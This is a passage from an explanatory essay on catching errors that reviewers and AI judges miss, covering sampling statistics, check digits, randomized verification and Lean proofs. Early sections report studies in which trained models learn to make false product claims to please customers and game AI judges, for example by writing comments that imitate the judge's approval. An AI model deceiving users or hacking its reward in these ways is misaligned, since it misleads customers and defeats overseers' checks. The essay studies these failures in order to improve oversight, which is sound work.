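Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simulated shop of this kind. The assistant had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did neither. They then used another model to classify the assistant's claims and compared those claims with the table.

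Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the product lacked it. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, that rate rose to 67.9%. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

True claims became more common as well, rising from 87.5% to 97.8% of the cases where the product had the feature. But the assistant's "yes" became much less informative. Before training, it was about seven times as likely when the feature was present as when it was absent, compared with only 1.4 times afterwards.

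Readers can't spot these false claims from the wording alone, because "it has 8K resolution" reads the same whether it is true or false. Liang and colleagues call the claims deceptive, and their measurements suggest that the model had not become much more confused about the facts. Still, a reward for pleasing customers could produce this pattern without any intent to deceive.

The lesson from both experiments for anyone who employs raters is that a rater who judges a summary without the document, or a product claim without the specification, can reward only how the answer sounds, even with more careful instructions.

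### Training against AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* examined such judges in 20 settings. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong solutions rather than rejections of correct ones. A model in training can exploit these approvals.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and then train on its own verdicts. He kept its accuracy low by suppressing its written reasoning. During training, the share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its approval rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. Approved wrong answers therefore went from about half of all answers to nearly three quarters, an increase that a filter could not produce because it can't add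 errors.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between approval and accuracy did not grow, which suggests that the judge's verdicts had caused the growth. The new errors also got past other judges. Gemma 3 12B, which comes from a different developer and had no part in the training, approved 92% of wrong answers afterward, up from 76%. Even when three judges from different developers had to agree, 55% of wrong answers passed after training, up from 44%. Reviewers from different developers can miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to.

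How much harm this does overall depends on the model's accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, d the judge's detection rate and q its false alarm rate. The judge approves a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − d) of all answers, so the approval rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)(1 − d) − aq.

This gap can never be more than 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In a run where Zhou let the model reason at length, the model's accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could be at most about 16 points. The measured gap was 9 points, but the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but a reviewer may still miss many of them.

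### What the approved errors look like

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics with rewards from AI judges. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Its answer has the right number of digits and the right last digit, and is what someone would get by carrying a 1 instead of a 2 from the units column. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the answer.

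Planning mistakes were more common than arithmetic slips like this one. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked as wrong. In 127 of them, the first mistake was in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. Another 54 began with an arithmetic slip and 28 with a misread quantity. Most of the rest were correct answers that the automatic check had misread, or cases where the reference answer was debatable. A rater who only rechecks the sums would miss most of these errors. It would help more to reread the question and check whether each step answers it.

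Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. After models were trained against them, the weakest judges accepted 98% to 99% of the models' wrong answers, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted about half. Judge size alone didn't explain the difference, since OLMo-2 7B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 89%.

The larger of Wang's two models improved by about 5 points in a control run that rewarded correct answers, but no judge's reward clearly improved accuracy. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either kind of reward, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. These models are tiny by current standards, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first.

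### When a weak judge lets obvious errors through

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics similar to the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

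Accuracy on new problems first rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only the reward and had no reason to stop training.

Many of the tricks that won approval were obvious enough that a person glancing at the answer would probably notice something odd. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's answers contained comments that imitated the judge, as though the solution had already passed. The model also declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

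This result qualifies the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. Training favours the errors that the judge misses, and those are near misses only if the judge reliably rejects obvious errors. One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of wrong answers that broke off before the end. If an AI judge has supplied the reward, it is worth having a person check a few outputs, because a human reader may easily spot the errors that the judge misses.

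Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, as human raters often see them in RLHF. The results were worse, because the judge based its preferences on things other than correctness. They did not test whether the same is true of people.

Training worked better in a version called debate, where the model also learned to argue against its own solutions and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and held up through further training. Training on the correct answers gave 77%. The researchers had to limit the model's criticism to 150 words because, without a limit, it wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

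On easier problems, Zhou got a larger effect by making the judge solve each problem itself and accept only answers that matched its own. With this verdict as the reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The judge could solve 93% of these problems itself. On the programming problems, where the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, making it solve each problem first slightly increased the gap between approval and correctness.

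## How many outputs to sample when reviewers miss errors

Training against a weak check can leave a model with more errors that reviewers overlook, so a team that relies on spot checks needs to know how large a sample would reveal the problem. Let p be the error rate, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong, and s the detection rate. A random output is both wrong and caught with probability ps. If a team reviews n random outputs from a large batch, its chance of catching at least one error is therefore

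1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and the team reviews 300 of them. Reviewers who notice every error will find at least one 95% of the time. Reviewers who notice only 20% of errors will find at least one 45% of the time, and would have to review about 1,500 outputs to reach 95%.

When errors are rare, the result depends almost entirely on ns, the number of outputs reviewed times the detection rate. Reviewing 300 outputs with a 20% detection rate is about as effective as reviewing 60 perfectly. So if independent recomputation catches nearly every error and takes less than five times as long as a glance that catches 20%, a team does better to recompute a smaller sample than to spend the same hours glancing at a larger one.

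If reviewers look only at features that the error preserves, s is zero and no sample is large enough.

### What a clean sample proves

Teams often review a sample, find no errors and conclude that errors are rare. The usual way to quantify "rare" is to find the highest error rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time. If n is the number of outputs reviewed, p is the error rate and s is the share of errors that reviewers catch, setting (1 − ps)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(ns), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If s is zero, there is no bound. After 300 outputs with no errors found, the bound is 1% for perfect reviewers and 5% for reviewers who catch a fifth of errors.

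The detection rate is an estimate. If reviewers find 2 of 10 planted errors, the best guess for s is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The bound after 300 clean outputs could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If reviewers find 20 of 100 planted errors, that range narrows to between 3% and 8%. A team with a clean sample may learn more from planting more errors than from reviewing more outputs.

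Auditing standards distinguish sampling risk from nonsampling risk but quantify only sampling risk. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines nonsampling risk broadly enough to cover both a low s and a check that could never have revealed the error. The PCAOB standard, in the wording that applies until December 15, 2026, treats this risk as something that planning, supervision and good practice can make negligible. An older footnote to the PCAOB appendix on sampling assumed it was negligible, which amounts to setting s close to 1. That assumption may be reasonable for an auditor matching invoices to a ledger, but it is a poor one for near-miss errors, so a team that borrows auditors' sample sizes will draw samples that are too small.

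*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of software code and design documents found 57% of the defects on average. Even at that detection rate, finding no errors in 300 outputs gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the error rate, rather than the 1% that would apply if reviewers caught every error.

### Correcting the flagged share

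Reviewers usually flag something, and some of what they flag is correct. If f is the false alarm rate, the share of outputs they flag is ps + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

true error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose reviewers with a 40% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flag 100 of 1,000 outputs. The corrected error rate is (10 − 5)/(40 − 5), or about 14%. Roughly 143 outputs are therefore wrong, and the reviewers caught 57 of them and missed 86. The other 43 flags were false alarms.

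This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a language model's failure rate, provided the judge does better than random guessing.

The correction works badly when errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, a detection rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%, reviewers flag six or seven outputs in 300, and on average fewer than one of those is wrong. One extra flag moves the corrected estimate by almost two percentage points, which is more than the error rate. Recomputing every flagged output first works better because it removes the false alarms. The team can then divide the share of sampled outputs confirmed wrong by the detection rate.

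### Why one average detection rate misleads

If a reviewer catches 90% of conspicuous errors and 10% of near misses, their overall detection rate depends on the mix of the two. Suppose a team plants equal numbers of both kinds and measures a detection rate of 50%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It then reviews outputs of which 10% are wrong, and nine in ten of those errors are near misses. The reviewers flag 6.3% of the outputs, which the formula converts to an estimated error rate of 2.9%, less than a third of the true rate. The formula would have given the correct 10% if the team had used the detection rate for the actual mix, which is 18%.

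In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) pointed out that a model in which a reader has the same chance of spotting every misprint can lead to extremely misleading conclusions if some misprints are harder to spot than others. The remedy is to plant near misses and conspicuous errors separately and report the detection rate for each.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also changes over time. In Zhou's experiment on self-judged mathematics, the judge's detection rate fell from 35% to 9% during training. Anyone who used the 35% rate to estimate errors after training would have badly underestimated how many there were.

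### The correction applied to AI judges

Researchers now use the formula to correct scores from AI judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's two error rates from a smaller calibration set of answers that people have also labelled. They add a confidence interval that reflects the sizes of the calibration set and the test set. In simulations with a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, the uncorrected score was too high when true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

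Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they compared, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on this task for the corrected score to beat an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

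Their condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate when half the answers are wrong. When only 5% are wrong, it must be about 96% accurate, even if it can score unlimited outputs for free. A team looking for rare near misses will often do better to skip the judge and have people recompute a random sample.

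The correction also depends on the judge having the same error rates on the new outputs as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how it can fail otherwise, using two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one pair of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

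This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. The formula divides by that difference, so a small difference magnifies every mistake in the numerator. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

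Fiedler got better results with a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, giving the judge less weight the worse it is. This method put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. He recommends reporting the gap between detection rate and false alarm rate for every model in a comparison, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between models.

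### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A team that has no planted errors can still estimate its detection rate if two reviewers check the same material independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 25, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If 20 errors are 40% of the total, the total is 50. The two lists contain 35 different errors, so both reviewers missed about 15.

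The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975. If two readers find a and b errors, with c in common, the total number of errors is roughly ab/c. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the idea back to an 1896 study of fish and a 1930 study of waterfowl. Biologists caught and marked some animals, then counted how many in a second catch were already marked.

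The estimate is rough when there are few errors. In the example, the usual formula gives a margin of about 15 errors either way. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that Pólya's estimate gets proportionally closer to the truth as the number of errors grows, if the readers work independently and each has a fixed chance of spotting any error. But his guarantee is very conservative. For readers with detection rates of 40% and 50%, a text needs around 50,000 errors before the proof guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth 95% of the time.

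Near misses violate the assumption that a reviewer is equally likely to find every error. If the same text also contained 50 errors that neither reviewer could see, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 50, though the total would be 100. The estimate is also too low when some errors are hard to find but not invisible. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors and they share 32.5, so the estimate is about 62 instead of 100. The lists overlap heavily because both reviewers find most of the easy errors, and the formula gives a lower estimate of the remaining errors when the overlap is larger.

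Tests on real inspections show this bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues applied several such methods to requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough. The paper recommends a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In simulations, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that estimates based on the overlap between just two inspectors' findings, with a correction for small numbers, led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the common practice of never reinspecting. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to look again, but a low one is weak evidence that the work is free of errors.

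False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely report the same false error, so their lists grow but the overlap doesn't. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers who were shortening the proof needed to know where each part of it was used. The researchers compared a simple text search with the compiler's record, which they treated as complete. About 18% of the search's matches between files were wrong, and the overlap estimate was 22% too high. Its confidence interval was narrow, about 90,700 to 91,900 uses, but well above the true 74,660. A team should therefore confirm each reported error before counting the overlap.

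Takamatsu and colleagues also recommend a separate estimate for each type of item, since their search found 97% of uses within a file but only 16% of those between files. In the example with easy and hard errors, separate estimates would give 50 for each type on average. But the expected overlap on the hard errors is half an error, so in most cases the two reviewers find none in common and the formula divides by zero. Some uses appear only after the computer has processed the proof, so no text search can find them, however many are compared. Similarly, a second reviewer who glances at the same surface features as the first adds little.

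### Where to sample

Errors are rarely spread evenly, and a team that knows where they cluster can find many more with the same effort. Suppose a batch of 10,000 outputs contains 100 errors, and 80 of them are in a risky group of 500 outputs, such as long sums with many close carries. The table shows how many errors a perfect reviewer would find on average in each of two samples of 300 outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Errors | Uniform sample: reviewed, errors found | Targeted sample: reviewed, errors found |
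|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 80 | 15, 2.4 | 250, 40 |
| Other | 9,500 | 20 | 285, 0.6 | 50, 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 300, 3 | 300, about 40 |

If reviewers catch 20% of the errors they see, they will find on average less than one error in the uniform sample and eight in the targeted one. If they catch none, they will find nothing in either sample, so the risky group needs a better check as well as more attention.

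The PCAOB standard similarly has auditors examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, then divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample from each.

A targeted sample overstates the overall error rate because it contains a disproportionate number of risky outputs. Here, 40 of the 300 sampled outputs have errors, or 13%, while the true rate is 1%. The team has to estimate the rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's size. Finding 40 errors in 250 risky outputs suggests 80 in the whole risky group of 500. Finding none in the 50 other outputs is weak evidence, since the upper bound is still 6%, or 570 errors in a group of 9,500. If the team wants the most precise estimate of the total rather than to find errors, a perfect reviewer should check about 90 risky outputs and 210 others.

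### Why some sampling must stay random

A list of risky outputs is based on past errors, so a team that reviews only those outputs won't notice if a new model makes its errors elsewhere. Auditors follow the rule that every item should have some chance of being selected, and a team can do the same by also reviewing a random sample of the outputs it considers safe.

Randomness is even more important when the producer adapts to the checks. Game theorists study this in inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain from breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers have no reason to pay if inspectors never check, but if inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay and the inspectors cost money but collect no fines. Neither policy is stable, so the solution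 is to check at random, just often enough that cheating costs as much on average as a ticket. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking 5% of passengers.

This number also changes when inspectors miss forged tickets. If they recognise only 20% of forgeries, they have to check 25% of passengers to make forgery equally unattractive. If they recognise fewer than 5%, even checking everyone would not deter a forger who cares only about money.

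Avenhaus reports that Munich's real figures roughly matched the formula but that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. He says this was partly because the checks were not purely random, and regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. In related work on arms control, inspectors do best by putting more effort where a violation would be more profitable, and violations also concentrate there. This supports checking high-stakes outputs more often, as long as the rest still face some risk of a check.

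The timing of checks should also be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and whose visits the other side can see. If there is one visit for four periods, and the penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. An inspector who can credibly commit to these odds does better, because the other side then has no reason to violate while a visit remains. In practice, a company could tell a contractor how often it checks without revealing which outputs it will pick.

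These models describe someone who chooses to break a rule, while most near-miss errors are accidents. But training can adapt to a fixed check without any intent, as in the RLHF experiment that rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. Drawing tests at random from a large, varied pool would leave fewer permanent gaps for training to exploit, though it wouldn't catch errors that every test in the pool misses.

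### Random positions within one output

The same reasoning applies to choosing which facts to check within a single output. Reviewers who always check the opening, the conclusion and the headline figure will never catch an error in the middle, however many reports they read. If a report contains 40 checkable facts and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks 4 at random has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one. The chance of catching the error is that 10% multiplied by the detection rate for that fact. A random number generator should select the facts after the output is final, because people tend to pick what stands out. Positions with a record of errors can have a higher chance of selection, but every position should have some chance.

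Whether to check a few facts in many reports or every fact in a few depends on how errors cluster. If each report has 40 facts and 1% of reports contain a single wrong one, the two approaches need about the same number of checks. If those bad reports each contain 10 wrong facts instead, checking 4 random facts catches a bad report 70% of the time. A reviewer who misses no errors would then need about 1,700 checks across 430 reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad report, compared with about 12,000 checks when reading 300 reports in full.

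Checking one middle digit of a product can take most of the work of the whole multiplication, so it makes more sense to recompute a random sample of products completely.

Sampling random sentences from a summary also can't reveal omissions, because the missing content isn't there to be sampled. The PCAOB standard addresses a similar problem, purchases missing from a company's accounts, by having auditors sample later payments and trace them back to the books. For a summary, the reviewer can pick random passages from the original document and check whether the summary should have included them.

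## Checks that do not depend on how an error looks

Recomputing a random sample of products leaves every product outside the sample unchecked. Some kinds of output can instead be checked with a short calculation that takes less work than recomputing and that a wrong answer is likely to fail, wherever the error is. A program can run this check on every output, so the team doesn't have to choose a sample.

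### Remainders

Dividing either 7,384 or 6,529 by nine leaves a remainder of 4, so their product must leave the same remainder as 4 × 4 = 16, which is 7. The correct answer, 48,210,136, leaves 7, but the wrong answer 48,270,136 leaves 4 and fails the check.

When divided by nine, a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits, because 10, 100 and every higher power of ten leave a remainder of 1. Each digit counts the same wherever it stands, so the check is as sensitive to an error in the middle of a number as to one at either end. For the same reason, it can't detect a change in the order of the digits. Swapping two digits a and b changes the number by (a − b) times the difference between two powers of ten, and that difference is always a multiple of nine (for example, 100,000 − 10,000 = 90,000).

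Comparing remainders after division by 11 catches many of these swaps. Powers of ten alternately leave remainders of 1 and 10, and 10 is equivalent to −1, so the remainder can be found by adding and subtracting the digits in turn, starting from the right. The correct answer gives 6 − 3 + 1 − 0 + 1 − 2 + 8 − 4 = 7. The factors leave 3 and 6, and 3 × 6 = 18 also leaves 7. Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the total by twice their difference, which is a multiple of 11 only if the digits are equal.

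| Answer | Error | Remainder after dividing by 9 | Remainder after dividing by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210,136 | None | 7 | 7 |
| 48,270,136 | One wrong digit | 4 | 2 |
| 48,120,136 | Neighbouring digits swapped | 7 | 9 |
| 48,012,136 | Digits two places apart swapped | 7 | 7 |

The check with 11 also suits the errors that Google's researchers found in long additions. It always catches a single close carry error, as the check with 9 does. Unless the number is a multiple of 11, it also catches a shift of one or three places, which the check with 9 misses, because such a shift reverses the sign of the number's remainder. It misses a shift of two places.

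A check that always uses the same divisor misses every error that is a multiple of it. If the checker instead picks the divisor at random after the answer is given, no error is certain to pass. Suppose the answer has eight digits and the checker picks from the 8,363 five-digit primes. A wrong answer passes only if the chosen prime divides the error. Any two different five-digit primes multiply to more than 100 million, so an error smaller than that is divisible by at most one of them. Every wrong eight-digit answer, however plausible, therefore has at most a 1 in 8,363 chance of passing. On paper, this check takes about as much work as redoing the multiplication, but it saves a computer a lot of work on very long numbers.

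### Check digits

Similar arithmetic protects numbers that people copy. A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others, so most copying errors break the relation between them. Most credit card numbers use the Luhn formula. For 4821, the formula doubles every other digit, starting with the rightmost, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. From right to left, this gives 2, 2, 7 and 4, which add up to 15. The check digit is 5, because it brings the total to a multiple of ten, and the full number is 48215. If a clerk types 48125, the total is 21, so the computer rejects it. Luhn catches every single wrong digit and every swap of adjacent digits except swaps between 09 and 90.

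Designers choose these codes to fit the mistakes people make. Kirtland's *Secure Data Transmission* lists 79.1% of errors as a single wrong digit and 10.2% as swaps of neighbouring digits, with every other listed kind below 1%. Verhoeff (1969) studied a sample of real errors and found a code that catches all errors of both common kinds with one decimal check digit, which people had thought impossible. His code combines digits using a table in which order matters, so 1 followed by 5 gives 6, but 5 followed by 1 gives 9.

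A check-digit code designed to catch clerks' errors may not suit a language model, which can make a different mix of errors. Check digits also protect a number only while it is being copied. If a program multiplies two numbers incorrectly and then adds a check digit to the result, the check digit will still be valid. A made-up identification number with one decimal check digit has about a one in ten chance of passing, so a valid number in a citation is weak evidence that the book exists.

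### A random test for a large calculation

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. A computer gets one entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, by multiplying each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adding up the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries and the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

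Suppose a program returns a matrix C that should equal AB. A test by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds checks it in four steps:

1. Make a column r of 1,000 entries, choosing 0 or 1 for each by a coin toss.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. One round takes about three million multiplications.

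In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's output, C, has 48 instead of 43. If r is (1, 0), then A(Br) is (19, 43) and Cr is (19, 48), so the test rejects C. It also rejects C if r is (1, 1). If r is (0, 1) or (0, 0), C passes because r multiplies the wrong entry by zero.

The same argument works for any wrong product. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d. In that row, Dr equals d times one coin toss plus a sum that depends on the other tosses. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two outcomes of the toss multiplying d makes the total zero, so C fails the check with probability at least 1/2. Twenty independent rounds miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576 and take about 6% of the original work.

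This holds even if only one of the million entries is wrong, no matter how small the error is. Recomputing 300 random entries would find that error only 0.03% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the coin tosses are random and the producer doesn't know them before fixing C. Otherwise, the producer could supply a C that is wrong only where r is 0, and it would pass. The arithmetic must also be exact. Computers usually round decimals, so a practical test has to allow small differences and can miss errors smaller than the tolerance. The answer-checking program that accepted errors of up to one part in ten thousand had the same weakness. The test also doesn't check whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

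Random values also help with checking algebra. Suppose a model expands (x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) as x³ + 6x² + 12x + 6, where the 12 should be 11. Substituting x = 0, a popular quick check, gives 6 on both sides, but the two sides differ at every other value. Two different cubic expressions in x can agree at no more than three values, so substituting a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 reveals an error at least 99.7% of the time.

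### Testing a program against itself

In 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test some programs by comparing a program's answers to different inputs. Suppose a program P should multiply its input by 7,384. For random y and z, P(y) + P(z) should equal P(y + z). If P nearly always passes this test, it must multiply nearly all inputs by the same number. That number could still be 7,385, so the tester also checks that P(y + 1) − P(y) is 7,384. Neither check requires knowing a correct product. In the theory, numbers wrap around at a fixed size, as on a car's odometer, so y + z is as random as y.

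A program that is usually right can also be used to correct its own errors. To multiply 7,384 by 6,529, split each factor at random, for example into 2,951 + 4,433 and 5,118 + 1,411. The program computes the four smaller products, and their sum is the answer. If it gets 1% of random products wrong, this sum is wrong at most 4% of the time. Repeating the process with five different splits and taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to about 0.06%.

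The method fails if the program is usually wrong. The small networks that Bai and colleagues trained got only about 1% of whole products right, so a majority vote would not help. The method also relies on the program giving the same answer to the same question every time, whatever it was asked before, which a chatbot may not do.

*Spot-Checkers*, a 1998 paper by Funda Ergün and colleagues, considers checks that don't read the whole output. One of them tests whether a long list is in order by picking a random entry and looking it up by binary search, which repeatedly halves the list as if it were sorted. In the list 51, 52, …, 100, 1, 2, …, 50, every search for a number from 1 to 50 goes the wrong way, so one lookup exposes the problem half the time. Comparing two random neighbours would probably miss the problem, because only one pair is in the wrong order, although half the entries are out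 of place. For a list of a million entries, a lookup takes about 20 comparisons.

This check can show only that the list is nearly in order. If one entry in a million is out of place, a few lookups will almost certainly miss it. Freivalds' test can detect a single wrong entry because each round combines every entry of C, whereas the check on the list reads only a few entries.

### Proofs that a few random looks can check

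A probabilistically checkable proof lets spot checks catch errors they would otherwise miss. The producer rewrites a proof so that a false claim leads to contradictions in many places, and a verifier can find one by checking a few random places.

A simple version starts with a list of 20 zeros and ones. For each of the 1,048,576 ways to select some of the entries, the producer writes down in a table whether their sum is odd or even. If two lists differ in one entry, their tables differ for every selection that includes it, which is half of them. Freivalds' test relies on the same reasoning. The verifier uses Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test to check that the table is close to one that some list would produce, and then reads a few more places in the table to check that the list meets the conditions of the proof.

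Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that every formal proof can be rewritten, without becoming impossibly long, so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. A true claim with a properly written proof always passes, while a false claim fails at least half the time, whatever the producer writes. Repeating the check reduces the remaining risk. The verifier may still accept a text with a few flaws if the claim is true.

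This convenience makes more work for the producer. In the simple version, 20 entries become more than a million. Later formats are far more compact, but the producer still needs a complete formal proof, with no step left to the reader's judgement, and must then convert it to the required format. The producer must also finalize the whole text before the verifier chooses where to look.

### A proof of 17 million lines

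Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, also makes the producer write out every step, but its software checks all of them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

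On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

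They checked four things: that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Only the first needed human judgement about mathematics. Two tools compared the statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and several checkers written in different programming languages examined the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of them took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

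The statement takes one line. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to trust the definition of the zeta function. Both the statement and the definition are in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where specialists had examined them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before this proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

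### Near misses in the statement

A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

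If an error makes a formal statement impossible to prove, the failed proof might lead someone to find the mistake. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Anyone who reviews a statement after its proof has passed should therefore look for missing parts of the conclusion, extra assumptions, and assumptions that contradict each other. The proof checker Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from contradictory assumptions.

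*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, counts 291 that were wrong and later corrected. Almost half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean handles numbers and operations. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also assigns a coefficient of 0 to each power above the polynomial's highest, so no polynomial could qualify. In another case, a misplaced bracket changed what a limit applied to.

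An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could make a proof seem to establish more than it did.

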